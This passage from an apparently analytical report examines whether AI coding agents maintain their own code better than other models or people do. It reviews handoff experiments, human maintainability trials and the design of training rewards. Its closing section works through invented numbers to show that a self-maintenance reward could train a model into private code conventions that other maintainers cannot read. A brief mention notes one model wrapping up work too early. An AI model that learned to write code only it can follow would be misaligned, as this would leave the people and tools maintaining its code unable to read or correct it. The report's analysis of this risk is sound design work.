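No published experiment seems to have tested every pairing of author model and maintainer model on finished code in whole repositories. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Patel and colleagues did so, and *Handoff Debt* lists only predecessor runs by Qwen, so the author model does not vary there either.

The closest test is in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), where Ganz, Nacson and colleagues had one model start on an issue from SWE-bench Verified and another take over partway through. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same family, Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, and swapped them in both directions at seven points. In one version, the second model received the task, the edited files and a note that a previous agent had worked on them, but no record of what that agent had done. The pass rates for this version,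 averaged over the seven points, are below.

| Family | Order | Cheaper model alone | Stronger model alone | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Cheaper, then stronger | 60.7% | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude | Stronger, then cheaper | 54.6% | 75.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | Cheaper, then stronger | 58.7% | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | Stronger, then cheaper | 63.6% | 85.8% | 75.4% |

A task counts only if the first model was still working when the swap came, so the two orders cover different tasks and the formula needs a small adjustment. Ganz and colleagues report how much of the gap between the two models is recovered when the stronger model finishes the task, and how much when it starts the task. If models had no advantage on their own work, the two shares should add up to about 100%. An advantage would lower the total.

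For the Claude models, the shares are 64% and 28%. They total 92%, which corresponds to an own-work advantage of about one point. For the GPT-5.6 models, the shares are 84% and 53%. Their total of 137% corresponds to an own-work disadvantage of four to five points, as if these models did better on each other's unfinished work than on their own.

The negative figure probably reflects the interruption more than authorship. The models working alone were never stopped, while the second model in a swap started with an empty context and could look at the problem afresh. Ganz and colleagues did not run the control that would settle this, which is to stop a model and restart it on its own files. A model stopped early may also have changed very little before the swap. Still, if models had a large advantage on their own work, it should have appeared in both families, and it did not.

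*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger grid of model pairs, though not on programming tasks. Each of nine models took over the last turn of conversations that each of the others had begun. One benchmark asked questions about a passage, and the other added more and more instructions about format and wording. The sum of two separate effects, one for the model that wrote the earlier turns and one for the model that took over, accounted for 70% of the variation in performance after a switch on the first benchmark and 74% on the second.

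Khraishi and colleagues publish the change in score for all 72 switches between models. On average, models scored about 2 points higher on the instruction benchmark after another model's turns than after their own, and 0.4 points higher on the questions, so the own-text advantage was negative on both. On the questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly did worse after a switch, whereas on the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved after every other model. These tests don't involve code, and a good earlier turn already satisfies some of the instructions, but the results give no reason to expect models to generally work best on their own text.

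Patel and colleagues have already produced most of what a proper crossing would need. Their four models share 406 tasks, so every pairing of models could be tested on the same tasks. Having each model also start from the other three models' versions would take 4,872 more runs, three times as many as the self-maintenance runs on those tasks.

### A habit or a real difficulty

In the *CROCODIL* grid, models mostly did not fail more often when they changed another model's code, which suggests that they could follow its idiosyncrasies. The open-weight models succeeded about as often on one another's functions but rewrote more of them than of their own, which looks like a habit of bringing code into line with their own conventions. The editing method may have caused part of this extra rewriting. A model that has to write out a whole function again will drift towards the text it would have written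 itself, and its own code is already close to that text. An agent that replaces only a few lines at a time has less opportunity to drift.

This is fairly good evidence against the worry for single functions, at least with models of this size. Zhong and colleagues tested no model as large as GPT-5 or Claude Opus, and the range of −2 to +3 points does not rule out a small advantage.

*CROCODIL* is much weaker evidence about whole programs, because the models writing its code had little freedom to be idiosyncratic. The developers had already fixed each function's inputs, output and surrounding data types, and the description could be very specific. For a function that decompresses files, it listed every stage of the original. In the receipt program, by contrast, model A chose to pack the category and the refund marker into one number, and the code that unpacks it may be in another file. A model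 writing single functions to a given signature could hardly make that choice, and an editor that could see the whole function would be less likely to misread it. If agents do write code that only they can follow, the problem is more likely to lie in decisions of this kind. So far, only Ganz and colleagues' swaps, which used half-finished work, have tested such decisions across models.

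## Deciding what is handed over besides the code

The sentence "the last digit is 1 for a refund" could have stopped model B from misreading the packed number in the receipt program. Model A may have written that sentence in a plan or in a message to the owner, but not in the code. If only model A gets its notes back for the follow-on task, the evaluator will conclude that only model A can follow the code, although model B might have managed with the same sentence.

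If notes raise any maintainer's resolve rate by n points but only the author gets them, the estimate of own-code advantage will be n points too high. This is because, in the four-cell formula, the two cells where a model maintains its own code rise by n and the other two stay the same. In the *CROCODIL* grid, the estimate averaged about half a point with Olmo3 7B excluded, so notes worth even three points would create an error much larger than the estimate itself.

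### What a record of the work is worth

KC and Budathoki measured the value of such information in *Handoff Debt*. They took 75 issues from SWE-bench Verified, rated as 15 minutes to four hours of work, and had the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B start on each. They interrupted it after its first edit to the source code (75 cases), after the first test or build result that followed (75) and after its first edit in response to a failed check (31). At each of these 181 points, they froze the repository and had a successor continue from it. The successors were Qwen in a new session, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B.

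Each successor continued from every point four times, with different information from its predecessor:

- Repository only: the frozen files and the original issue.
- Raw trace: also the full log of the predecessor's commands, their output and its edits.
- Summary notes: instead of the log, a free-form summary of it by the predecessor's model.
- Structured notes: a form with fixed fields. Software fills in facts such as the changed files and the last test command, and the predecessor's model adds what remains uncertain, what may need undoing and what to do next.

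Every prompt included a warning that an earlier agent had worked on the repository and that its work might be wrong. The first prompt's median length was 7,200 characters with only the repository, about 10,000 with either kind of notes, and 87,000 with the raw trace.

The table covers all 2,172 runs. An event is one action by the agent or one result it gets back. Prompt tokens count all the text the model reads over the run.

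| Successor to Qwen | Information | Solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63M |
| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81M |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60M |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66M |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74M |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30M |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32M |
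| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32M |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94M |
| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66M |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30M |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30M |

Information from the predecessor cut median events by 20 to 59% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. Even the long raw trace reduced total prompt tokens, because the successor explored less. The percentages for events compare the medians of groups of runs. When KC and Budathoki instead paired each run with the repository-only run from the same point, the savings were smaller. The interval for Qwen with the raw trace is 42 to 50%, compared with 59% from the group medians, and for Gemma with structured notes it is 1 to 18%, compared with 20%. The token counts also leave out the tokens used to write the notes.

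The gains in solved tasks were less even. The raw trace added 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Notes added 9 to 11 points for Devstral, but the gains of 1 to 5 points for the other two could be due to chance. The published intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 181 points were independent, when up to three come from the same issue.

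Much of Devstral's gain from summary notes came from not breaking finished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the frozen code already passed the official tests, so the successor only had to keep it working. Devstral broke 14 of these when it had only the repository, but one when it also had summary notes. Overall, it solved 17 more tasks with the notes. Of these, 13 were already solved when it took over and 3 were ordinary unfinished work.

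Handing over information helped most after a failed check. There, the raw trace added 12.9 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral, though this is based on only 31 data points. At that stage, the successor can't tell from the files which test failed or why the predecessor made its last edit.

### Why Qwen's lead is not an own-code advantage

When given only the repository, Qwen solved more tasks by continuing its own unfinished work than Gemma or Devstral did by continuing that same work. But the results cover only code that Qwen started, and Qwen may have done better because it is the strongest of the three models.

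Event counts are no better as evidence of how easy code is to follow, because Gemma works in fewer steps whoever wrote the code. It needed half as many events as Qwen to take over Qwen's work. When Gemma was the first model to work on these issues, it also had a median of 49 events, against 107 for Qwen.

The main results all come from runs that continue Qwen's work, but an appendix to *Handoff Debt* describes a larger check in which each of the three models served as both predecessor and successor. This check covers 510 interruption points and 6,120 runs. Handing over the raw trace reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings. Detailed figures are available only for Devstral as the successor, and they cover median events but not solved rates.

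| Predecessor | Points | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 181 | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Gemma | 145 | 179 | 97 | 141 | 131 |
| Devstral | 184 | 173 | 95 | 133 | 137 |

Devstral needed almost as many events to continue its own work as to continue the other models', and Qwen's log and notes saved it more events than its own did. This is evidence that a model's own unfinished work is no easier for it to continue, but the evidence is slight because the interruption points differ. Devstral's runs produced 40 points after a failed check and Gemma's only 14, and models taking over from Qwen needed the most events at such points.

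These figures don't allow an estimate of own-code advantage, but the runs behind them might. All three predecessors reached a first source edit on nearly all of the 75 issues (75, 73 and 72). The solved rates for handovers at that point, with only the repository passed on, would let us compare every pairing of the three authors and three maintainers on almost the same issues.

### Interrupted work and finished code

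Even that grid would cover only unfinished work. An interrupted agent has not had a chance to remove its scratch files or complete a half-made change, and its successor works on the same issue instead of a follow-on task. KC and Budathoki acknowledge that the official tests check whether the patch is correct, not whether it is maintainable. Notes are probably more useful here than they would be for finished code, which has fewer incomplete changes to explain.

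A comparison by Jin and colleagues is closer to maintenance. Their agents submitted a fix for one bug before moving to the next, which they started either in a new conversation or with the whole earlier conversation in context. Keeping the earlier conversation raised the average resolve rate only from 36.5% to 36.9%. Jin and colleagues suggest that earlier fixes have already damaged the repository by then, and that having a record of those changes doesn't repair it.

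GPT-5.5 was the exception, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%. It gained 7 to 8 points in the two configurations that summarised the conversation or passed edits to a second agent, but lost 1.6 points in the plain one. So a log of finished work may help most models little, but in some set-ups its effect could still be mistaken for a large advantage from an agent continuing its own code.

### When one model hands over to itself

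Self-maintenance can also involve a handover. Anthropic describes a harness for building complete applications over several hours, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation so that the same session can continue, did not solve the problem. The harness therefore used context resets, clearing the context and starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff that contained the previous agent's state and the next steps. The model stayed the same, but each new session depended on the handoff for the information it needed to continue.

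Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". The hosted service it describes keeps a full log of each session outside the context window, and the model can reread any part of it.

In practice, an agent that continues its own work may have handoff notes, a compacted conversation or a searchable log. SlopCodeBench's clean containers are stricter because they keep only the working folder. This is realistic for an owner who returns a month later and opens a new session, but not for an agent that builds ten features in an afternoon.

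An agent that has the full record may also fail to use it well. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents 200 tasks from 19 Python repositories. Each agent did every task once without interruption and once interleaved with four other unfinished tasks from the same repository. Each run was a single conversation, and each task had its own copy of the files, so the tasks couldn't interfere with each other on disk. Interleaving lowered the resolve rate by 11.5 points on average, and by 6.0 to 15.0 points for individual agents. The agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks or lost track of their progress.

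Chang and colleagues then added a module that selects the history relevant to the current task and keeps a short summary of the task's state. In the OpenCode harness, the module raised completion of the interleaved tasks by 5.5 to 15.5 points. A full log is therefore not the most helpful thing to give an agent, even when the agent wrote it.

### The same notes do not help everyone equally

An evaluator can make the comparison fair by giving every maintainer the same notes or by giving no notes at all. Giving no notes is simpler, because the same notes help some maintainers more than others.

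In the mid-task swaps by Ganz and colleagues, the second model received either the full log or only the edited files. When the stronger model took over, removing the log raised its pass rate by 3.1 points for the Claude pair and 12.2 for the GPT-5.6 pair. When the cheaper model took over, removing the log lowered its pass rate by 4.7 and 5.6 points respectively. A stronger model apparently does better without seeing a weaker model's mistakes, while a weaker model benefits from seeing a stronger one's reasoning. The log also affects the estimate of own-work advantage, since the GPT-5.6 models had a disadvantage of four to five points on their own work without the log and about two points with it.

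In *Handoff Debt*, the raw trace helped all three successors. The study used models closer in size than Ganz and colleagues did, and its prompts presented the trace as a previous agent's work, whereas theirs presented it as the receiving model's own. This labelling probably explains little of the difference in results, because when Ganz and colleagues told the stronger Claude model that another model had done the earlier work, its pass rate rose by only 1.2 points.

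It may also matter who writes the notes. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave three models general lessons from other coding tasks, written by the same model or another one. GPT-5-mini solved 54.3% of tasks with its own lessons, and 51.8% and 52.8% with lessons from two other models. DeepSeek V3.2 did one percentage point better with its own lessons, and Qwen3-Coder did equally well with either. The differences are small, and these lessons aren't handoff notes. Still, if one model writes the notes for every model in the test, it may benefit from them slightly more than the others.

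Having a third model write the notes removes the advantage of reading one's own notes, but some models will still use them better than others. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) gave six receiving models either structured notes written by GPT-4.1 or an equally long excerpt from the end of the transcript. On 739 synthetic tasks, none of which involved editing code, five of the models had average scores 3.0 to 7.9 points higher with the notes than with the excerpt. Kimi K2's average score was 3.3 points lower with the notes, although it met every requirement on more tasks.

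### Choosing what to hand over

Whether to hand over the documents in the repository is a separate decision. If model A explains the packed number in a comment or a design document, that explanation is part of what model A delivered, and every later maintainer can read it. Removing such documents would penalise authors who write them.

Instruction files for agents are a special case because their names depend on the harness. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, while Codex loads AGENTS.md. If model A works in Claude Code and leaves a CLAUDE.md, its next session will read the file automatically, but model B in Codex may never open it. The evaluator should copy the file to the name each harness uses, as Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026).

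One study found that context files, which give an agent general guidance about a project, make little difference to success. On 138 tasks from 12 repositories, files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points and files written by a model lowered it by 2 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The model-written files also raised costs by 20 to 23%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python repositories, though its sample was too small to rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 points. The general guidance tested in both studies is less likely to matter than an explanation of the one number the next task depends on.

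| What every maintainer receives | What the result measures | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | How well the code explains itself | Authors who documented their decisions elsewhere lose credit |
| Code and repository documents | How maintainable the delivered work is | Files that only one harness loads |
| The same handoff notes | How well others can continue after a good briefing | Who wrote the notes |
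| The full log | How well others can continue the author's session | Stronger and weaker models may react in opposite ways |

To test whether finished code is maintainable, the second option is usually best, with every maintainer starting in a fresh session. Maintainers then get what a newcomer normally gets, and the code's author has no extra help. The evaluator can later rerun the tasks that model B failed, once with model A's notes and once without, because a second attempt may succeed by luck. If model B can add the second currency only with the notes, a comment in the code might have been enough. If it still breaks the refunds with the notes, the problem is more likely to be the code itself or model B.

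## Handing the code to people

People make most of the later changes to agents' code. Rahman and colleagues attribute 86% of those changes to people even for code by the autonomous agent Devin. To test this kind of handoff, an evaluator gives the starting code and the follow-on request to someone who has never seen the program, then records whether the required tests pass and how long the work takes. For instance, the colleague would get model A's receipt program and the request for a second currency.

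### Why people are harder to test than models

Model A can add the second currency to a person's version of the program and then, in a new session, to its own, because nothing carries over from the first session. The colleague would remember the first attempt and so find the second version easier, whoever wrote it. The evaluator therefore has to give the two versions to different people, and differences in their skill can affect the comparison. Assigning people at random makes the average skill of the two groups similar, but only if the groups are large enough.

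The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Researchers often express this size as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people. A medium difference (d = 0.5) requires about 64 people per group, and a small one (d = 0.2) about 400.

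Each of those people needs hours for the work. Patel and colleagues avoided a lot of recruiting in CodeThread, where four models wrote 1,624 versions of the code for the shared tasks. If a developer needed two and a half hours for a follow-on task, one attempt at each version would take about 4,000 hours.

Developers also differ in what they already know. Someone who takes four hours to add a feature to a Java program may have spent three of them learning the framework. The evaluator can either recruit only people who know the technology, which makes recruiting even harder, or ask developers about their experience and adjust the results for it.

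Evaluators also have to decide whether the maintainer may use an AI assistant. A ban tests whether a person can follow the code unaided, but it is hard to enforce when people work at home. Allowing an assistant is closer to how many developers now work, but the assistant may then make the whole change, and the evaluator learns little about whether the person could have made it.

### New developers extend AI-assisted code

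In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first randomised trial of the maintainability of code written by AI-assisted developers. They predicted that AI assistance would help the next developer. Before collecting data, they published their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2024), which made it harder to pick whichever measure gave a striking result afterwards.

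The experiment used RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,000 lines in 47 files. Software consultants had written it with deliberate flaws. Participants acted as consultants whose client wanted a new feature and code that was "easy to read and maintain". In the first phase, they added a filter for total recipe time and fixed a planted bug. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and, without using AI, added a filter for cost per serving. A solution counted only if it passed the acceptance tests.

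Of the 449 people who signed up, 92% were professional developers. The 118 who already preferred working with AI were assigned to the first phase with an AI assistant. Another 106, chosen at random from the rest, were assigned to the same phase without AI, and the remaining 225 were assigned to the second phase. About a third of each group finished. They produced 39 AI-assisted and 37 unassisted solutions in the first phase, and 40 extensions of AI-assisted code and 35 of unassisted code in the second.

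The table compares the two groups in the second phase. Perceived productivity is a participant's average agreement with ten statements about the work. CodeHealth is a score from 1 to 10 that falls with each structural flaw a tool detects. CodeScene, where Borg works, sells the tool. Test coverage is the share of lines that the project's own tests run.

| Measure | AI-assisted starting code | Unassisted starting code | Difference (95% interval) |
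|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, median | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
| Perceived productivity, mean | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |
| CodeHealth, mean | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Test coverage, median | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Although the CodeHealth averages are similar, there are some differences in structure. Seven of the 40 people who extended AI-assisted code introduced an overly complex condition, compared with one of the other 35. But three of the 40 introduced code that relied too heavily on passing basic values such as numbers and text between functions, compared with nine of the 35.

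Borg and colleagues also fitted Bayesian models, which combine the data with an initial assumption about the effect. The models adjusted for the first developer's Java skill and habitual use of AI. If that developer was a habitual AI user, assistance in the first phase cut the next developer's time by an estimated 12.6%, but the interval runs from 46% less time to 33% more. The model gave a 76% chance of any speed-up, but this fell below 40% with a more pessimistic initial assumption, so the data don't settle whether assistance sped up or slowed down the next developer. The estimate for CodeHealth was more certain, at 0.10 points higher (0.02 to 0.19) after a habitual AI user had worked with an assistant.

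Working times varied widely. One participant in the second phase reported needing less than five minutes for the code changes, while another took 13 hours after spending 12 to 16 hours studying the technology. About half of all participants across the two phases didn't finish in one uninterrupted sitting, so the researchers relied mostly on those participants' own estimates of their working time. Participants mentioned the technology in 28 comments, often because it was unfamiliar. These differences would make a modest effect of the starting code hard to detect.

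### What the null result excludes

The plan called for at least 64 people per group in the second phase. With groups of 40 and 35, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size d was about 0.66 or more. The chance was 57% for a medium difference and 17% for a small one.

The upper end of the interval for completion time is a slowdown of 38 minutes, or 22% of the 173 minutes for unassisted code. This is good evidence that AI-assisted code did not take the next developer 50% longer. But the experiment cannot rule out a 20% slowdown, which would matter a great deal to a team if it applied to every change.

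Comparing finishing times would also miss code so difficult that people gave up on it. The researchers generally invited three people to extend each solution. Of the people invited to extend the 39 AI-assisted solutions, 40 finished, as did 35 of those invited to extend the 37 unassisted ones, so people don't seem to have given up more often on AI-assisted code.

A more serious limitation is that the study randomized who received which code, but not who wrote code with AI. The AI users had chosen to use it, and more of them were beginners in Java. If assistants make code harder to extend, this difference in skill could have exaggerated the harm. If assistants instead raise beginners' code to the level of more experienced developers' code, equal results would hide that benefit. The Bayesian models adjust for Java skill, but only using participants' self-ratings on a three-point scale.

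The assistants also predate today's agents. Data collection ended in January 2025, and the most common tools were GitHub Copilot (21 of the 39 AI-assisted solutions), ChatGPT (13) and the code editor Cursor (9). Nobody gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. One participant came close by letting an assistant called Cline do most of the work while guiding it as they would a new colleague. That solution added 3,094 lines and had the first phase's highest CodeHealth score, 9.12.

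Most solutions were much smaller. The median AI-assisted one added 123 lines to an application whose overall structure people had already decided, so these developers had little need to make decisions about how the program stores its data, such as model A's packed number.

Borg and colleagues speculate that assistants may make code less idiosyncratic, because language models tend to produce standard solutions with few surprises for the next reader. This is a reasonable argument against the worry about self-maintenance, but a solution that is standard for a model can still surprise a person. Their experiment did not test how predictable the code was.

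### Students extend what their own agent wrote

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied people working with a real coding agent, but did not hand the agent's code to anyone else. They randomly gave 54 computer science students one of two tools based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and let the student accept or reject the changes. The other was a chatbot that could not see the files and gave only general syntax help, in snippets of at most five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

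The students had 50 minutes to build a browser game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They then answered 12 questions about their own code. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone could use only the chatbot for this last task, because a complete ban on AI would have been hard to enforce.

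So each student extended their own submission. Students in the agent group continued code that an agent had written under their direction. This case falls between self-maintenance and a handoff to a stranger, because the agent no longer makes the changes but the student had chosen the prompts and could watch the game develop. The receipt program's owner would be in the same position if model A became unavailable and the owner had to add the second currency without it.

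The students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but they understood their code less well. The table gives the average score for each type of question.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
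| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The first two types of question mainly test memory, which matters less to a maintainer who has the files open. The third is more worrying, because the students could see the snippet and still misjudged its purpose. The groups did equally well on the fourth. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves.

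The extension task showed no clear difference. Agent users met 3.8 percentage points more of its requirements, with an interval from 16.3 points fewer to 23.9 more. Balepur and colleagues attribute the small difference to two effects that nearly cancel out. They estimate that starting from a more complete game raised the agent users' scores by 17.7 points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by 20.4.

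This explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomly assigned the tools students used, not how well they understood their code. Students who understood their code better may also have been better programmers in ways the short background quiz didn't capture. The interval is also wide enough that an owner whose agent becomes unavailable could be considerably worse off than one who wrote the program, or considerably better off.

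### Self-written, generated and unseen code

A third experiment includes code that the participants had never seen. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, recruited 38 students, academic staff and professional developers, and analysed the results of the 35 who finished. The experiment used three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, converting a percentage into a grade and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another with the help of a chat model, Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of the remaining one.

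The participants then received code for all three tasks, with errors planted by the experimenter, such as a reversed logical condition or an off-by-one count. They had to find four errors in the code they had written themselves, four in the code they had produced with the chat model and five in a prepared solution they had not seen. Nobody had told them about this part beforehand, so they had no special reason to study their code while producing it. Because everyone worked under all three conditions, differences in skill largely cancel out. Researchers can use this design with people if they give each condition a different task and vary which task goes with which condition.

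| | Self-written | Generated with the chat model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time until submission | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of found errors attributed to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |
| Median self-rating of understanding, out of 5 | 5 | 5 | not collected |

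After adjustment for the task, its order and the participants' experience, finding an error took 21.7% less time in self-written code than in generated code. This difference is barely distinguishable from zero, with an interval of about 1% to 38%. The disadvantage of unseen code is much clearer, as finding an error there took 2.1 times as long as in generated code and 2.7 times as long as in self-written code.

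Participants noticed the difference less often than one might expect from the measurements. Of the 33 with usable ratings, 18 rated their understanding of both solutions equally, 12 rated it higher for their own and 3 for the generated one. Still, each additional point of rated understanding went with 19.6% less time per error. In the interviews, all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own.

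Participants who kept more of the chat model's code in their solution, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, later took longer to find errors. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One had stopped once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

On tasks this small, the loss of understanding added little time. The chat model shortened programming from an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, and participants spent only 30 seconds longer searching for errors. But they missed one error in five in the generated code, compared with about one in nine in their own. The added time could be greater in a larger program, where a maintainer may have to search many files.

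### Unreadable code and unread code

Suppose the colleague takes over the receipt program and breaks the refunds. The packed number may be hard for anyone to read, in which case someone should rewrite the code. Or the colleague may have made the mistake because they had never opened the file before, and would have made a similar one in any unfamiliar program. In that case, they need an afternoon with the code or the owner's help.

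To find out whether agent code is harder to read than human code, an evaluator has to compare people extending agent code with people extending human code, and both groups must be new to the code. To find out how much previous contact with the code helps, the evaluator gives the same code to people who have worked with it and people who have not.

| Comparison | Does the code differ? | Does previous contact differ? | Result |
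|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers extend AI-assisted or unassisted code (Borg and colleagues) | Yes | No | No clear difference |
| Generated code and unseen code (Oertel and colleagues) | Somewhat | Yes | Unseen code takes 2.1 times as long per error |
| Self-written code and generated code (Oertel and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Generated code takes 1.3 times as long per error |
| Chatbot users and agent users (Balepur and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Agent users understand less but extend about equally well |

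The first row isolates readability, although for AI-assisted code rather than fully agent-written code. The second row comes closest to isolating the effect of having worked with the code before. A language model had also written the unseen solutions for two of the three tasks, so participants were often comparing generated code they had worked with to generated code they had not. The factor of 2.1 probably overstates the value of having read the code, because participants had also never tried to solve the unseen task and so knew the problem less well.

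The last two rows combine two causes. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the agent's users had not written the code, and they also had more of it to understand. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, probably in part because their games met more of the requirements.

Comparisons among the agent users suggest that it matters both whether students read the code and how readable it is. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes without reviewing them, though the more careful reviewers also knew more about web development to begin with. Students whose agents had written shorter files with fewer comments also did better. Both patterns come from only 27 students, and Balepur and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

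People's own explanations don't reliably separate the causes. Eight participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues, most of them relative novices, said the generated code was hard to follow because it differed from what they expected, for example by using functions they didn't know. Another participant said human-written code was usually easier to understand and cited the unseen solution as an example, but a language model had written it.

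Giving each finished game from the student experiment to a second student who had never seen it would help explain why the agent users understood their code poorly. If these newcomers did worse on the agent's games than on the chatbot users' games, after allowing for how complete each game was, that would mean the agent's code was harder to read. If they did equally well on both, the agent users' poor comprehension would have more to do with not having written or carefully read the code. Comparing agent users with newcomers on the same games would also show how much someone learns from supervising an agent.

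Because previous contact with a program has a large effect, the human baseline should be another newcomer who takes over a program that a person wrote. If the colleague does worse with model A's program than a developer does with their own, the difference could come from unfamiliarity rather than from the agent's code.

Searches of research preprints found no 2026 experiment in which people extend whole repositories that an agent wrote. Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Developers could take over the programs that agents built for SlopCodeBench and attempt the next feature, using the benchmark's specifications and tests. The experiment still lacks programs that people wrote to the same specifications, which other developers unfamiliar with the code would have to extend for comparison.

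## What a model would learn if trained on each design

A developer can use the same episodes to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Coding agents usually receive the reward when the code they just wrote passes its tests. To reward maintainability, the developer would add a second step, in which a maintainer attempts a follow-on task on that code and the author receives a reward if the maintainer succeeds.

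The choice of maintainer matters more in training than in evaluation. When used for evaluation, a self-maintenance test only fails to detect model A's packed number, but training on that test could teach the model to pack numbers regularly.

### What each reward favours

Suppose model A labels the fields of a receipt in some programs and packs them into one number in others. Under a self-maintenance reward, a new session of model A then adds support for a second currency. Whenever it unpacks the number correctly and the tests pass, training strengthens both packing as author and unpacking as maintainer in the same weights. The updated model packs more often, so it gets more practice at unpacking, which further increases the reward for packing. Model B takes no part, so the reward doesn't depend on whether model B could have read the number.

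Most of what a model learns from this reward would probably still be good practice. Code that is hard for everyone to maintain, such as the rounding rule copied into six places, lowers model A's reward, so training discourages it. A private convention becomes more common only if it helps model A at least as much as clear code would.

In a handoff to a fixed model, model B's weights never change, so it cannot learn model A's convention. Model A can increase its reward only by writing code that suits model B. If several fixed models take turns as maintainer, model A gets the most reward for code that suits all of them.

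The table gives invented success rates on the follow-on task for the two styles.

| Style of the starting code | Model A maintains | Model B maintains | Model C maintains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Packed number | 84% | 50% | 45% |

The packed number scores 4 points higher than labelled fields when the same agent maintains its own code. Labelled fields score 25 points higher when either model B or model C takes over. If all three models take turns, labelled fields score 75% and the packed number scores about 60%.

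Even the 4-point advantage compounds over training. Suppose each round trains the model to imitate only the successful episodes. Under self-maintenance, the ratio of packed to labelled programs grows by a factor of 84 ÷ 80 = 1.05 per round. If 10% of programs use the packed number at first, 56% do after 50 rounds and 94% after 100. In a handoff to model B, the ratio shrinks by a third per round, so the share falls from 10% to 1.4% after five rounds.

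A developer could also mix the designs and send only some follow-on tasks to model B. The packed number loses once model B's share exceeds

gain for model A ÷ (gain for model A + loss for model B) = 4 ÷ (4 + 25) ≈ 14%

So occasional handoffs are enough to discourage a convention that badly confuses other models. But if the packed number lowered model B's score by only 2 points, model B would have to take over more than two-thirds of the tasks to discourage it. Averaging scores across a panel has a similar weakness, since a style that helps two members a lot can be rewarded even if it hurts the third. Rewarding the lowest score on the panel would prevent that, but the model being trained would then learn whatever style suits the weakest maintainer.

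The example assumes that model A is good at reading packed numbers from the start. If it began at 78%, labelled fields would get a higher reward, and packing might disappear before model A had enough practice reading packed numbers. Which convention a model learns may depend on luck early in training, so two runs could end up with different conventions.

### Private conventions in a card game

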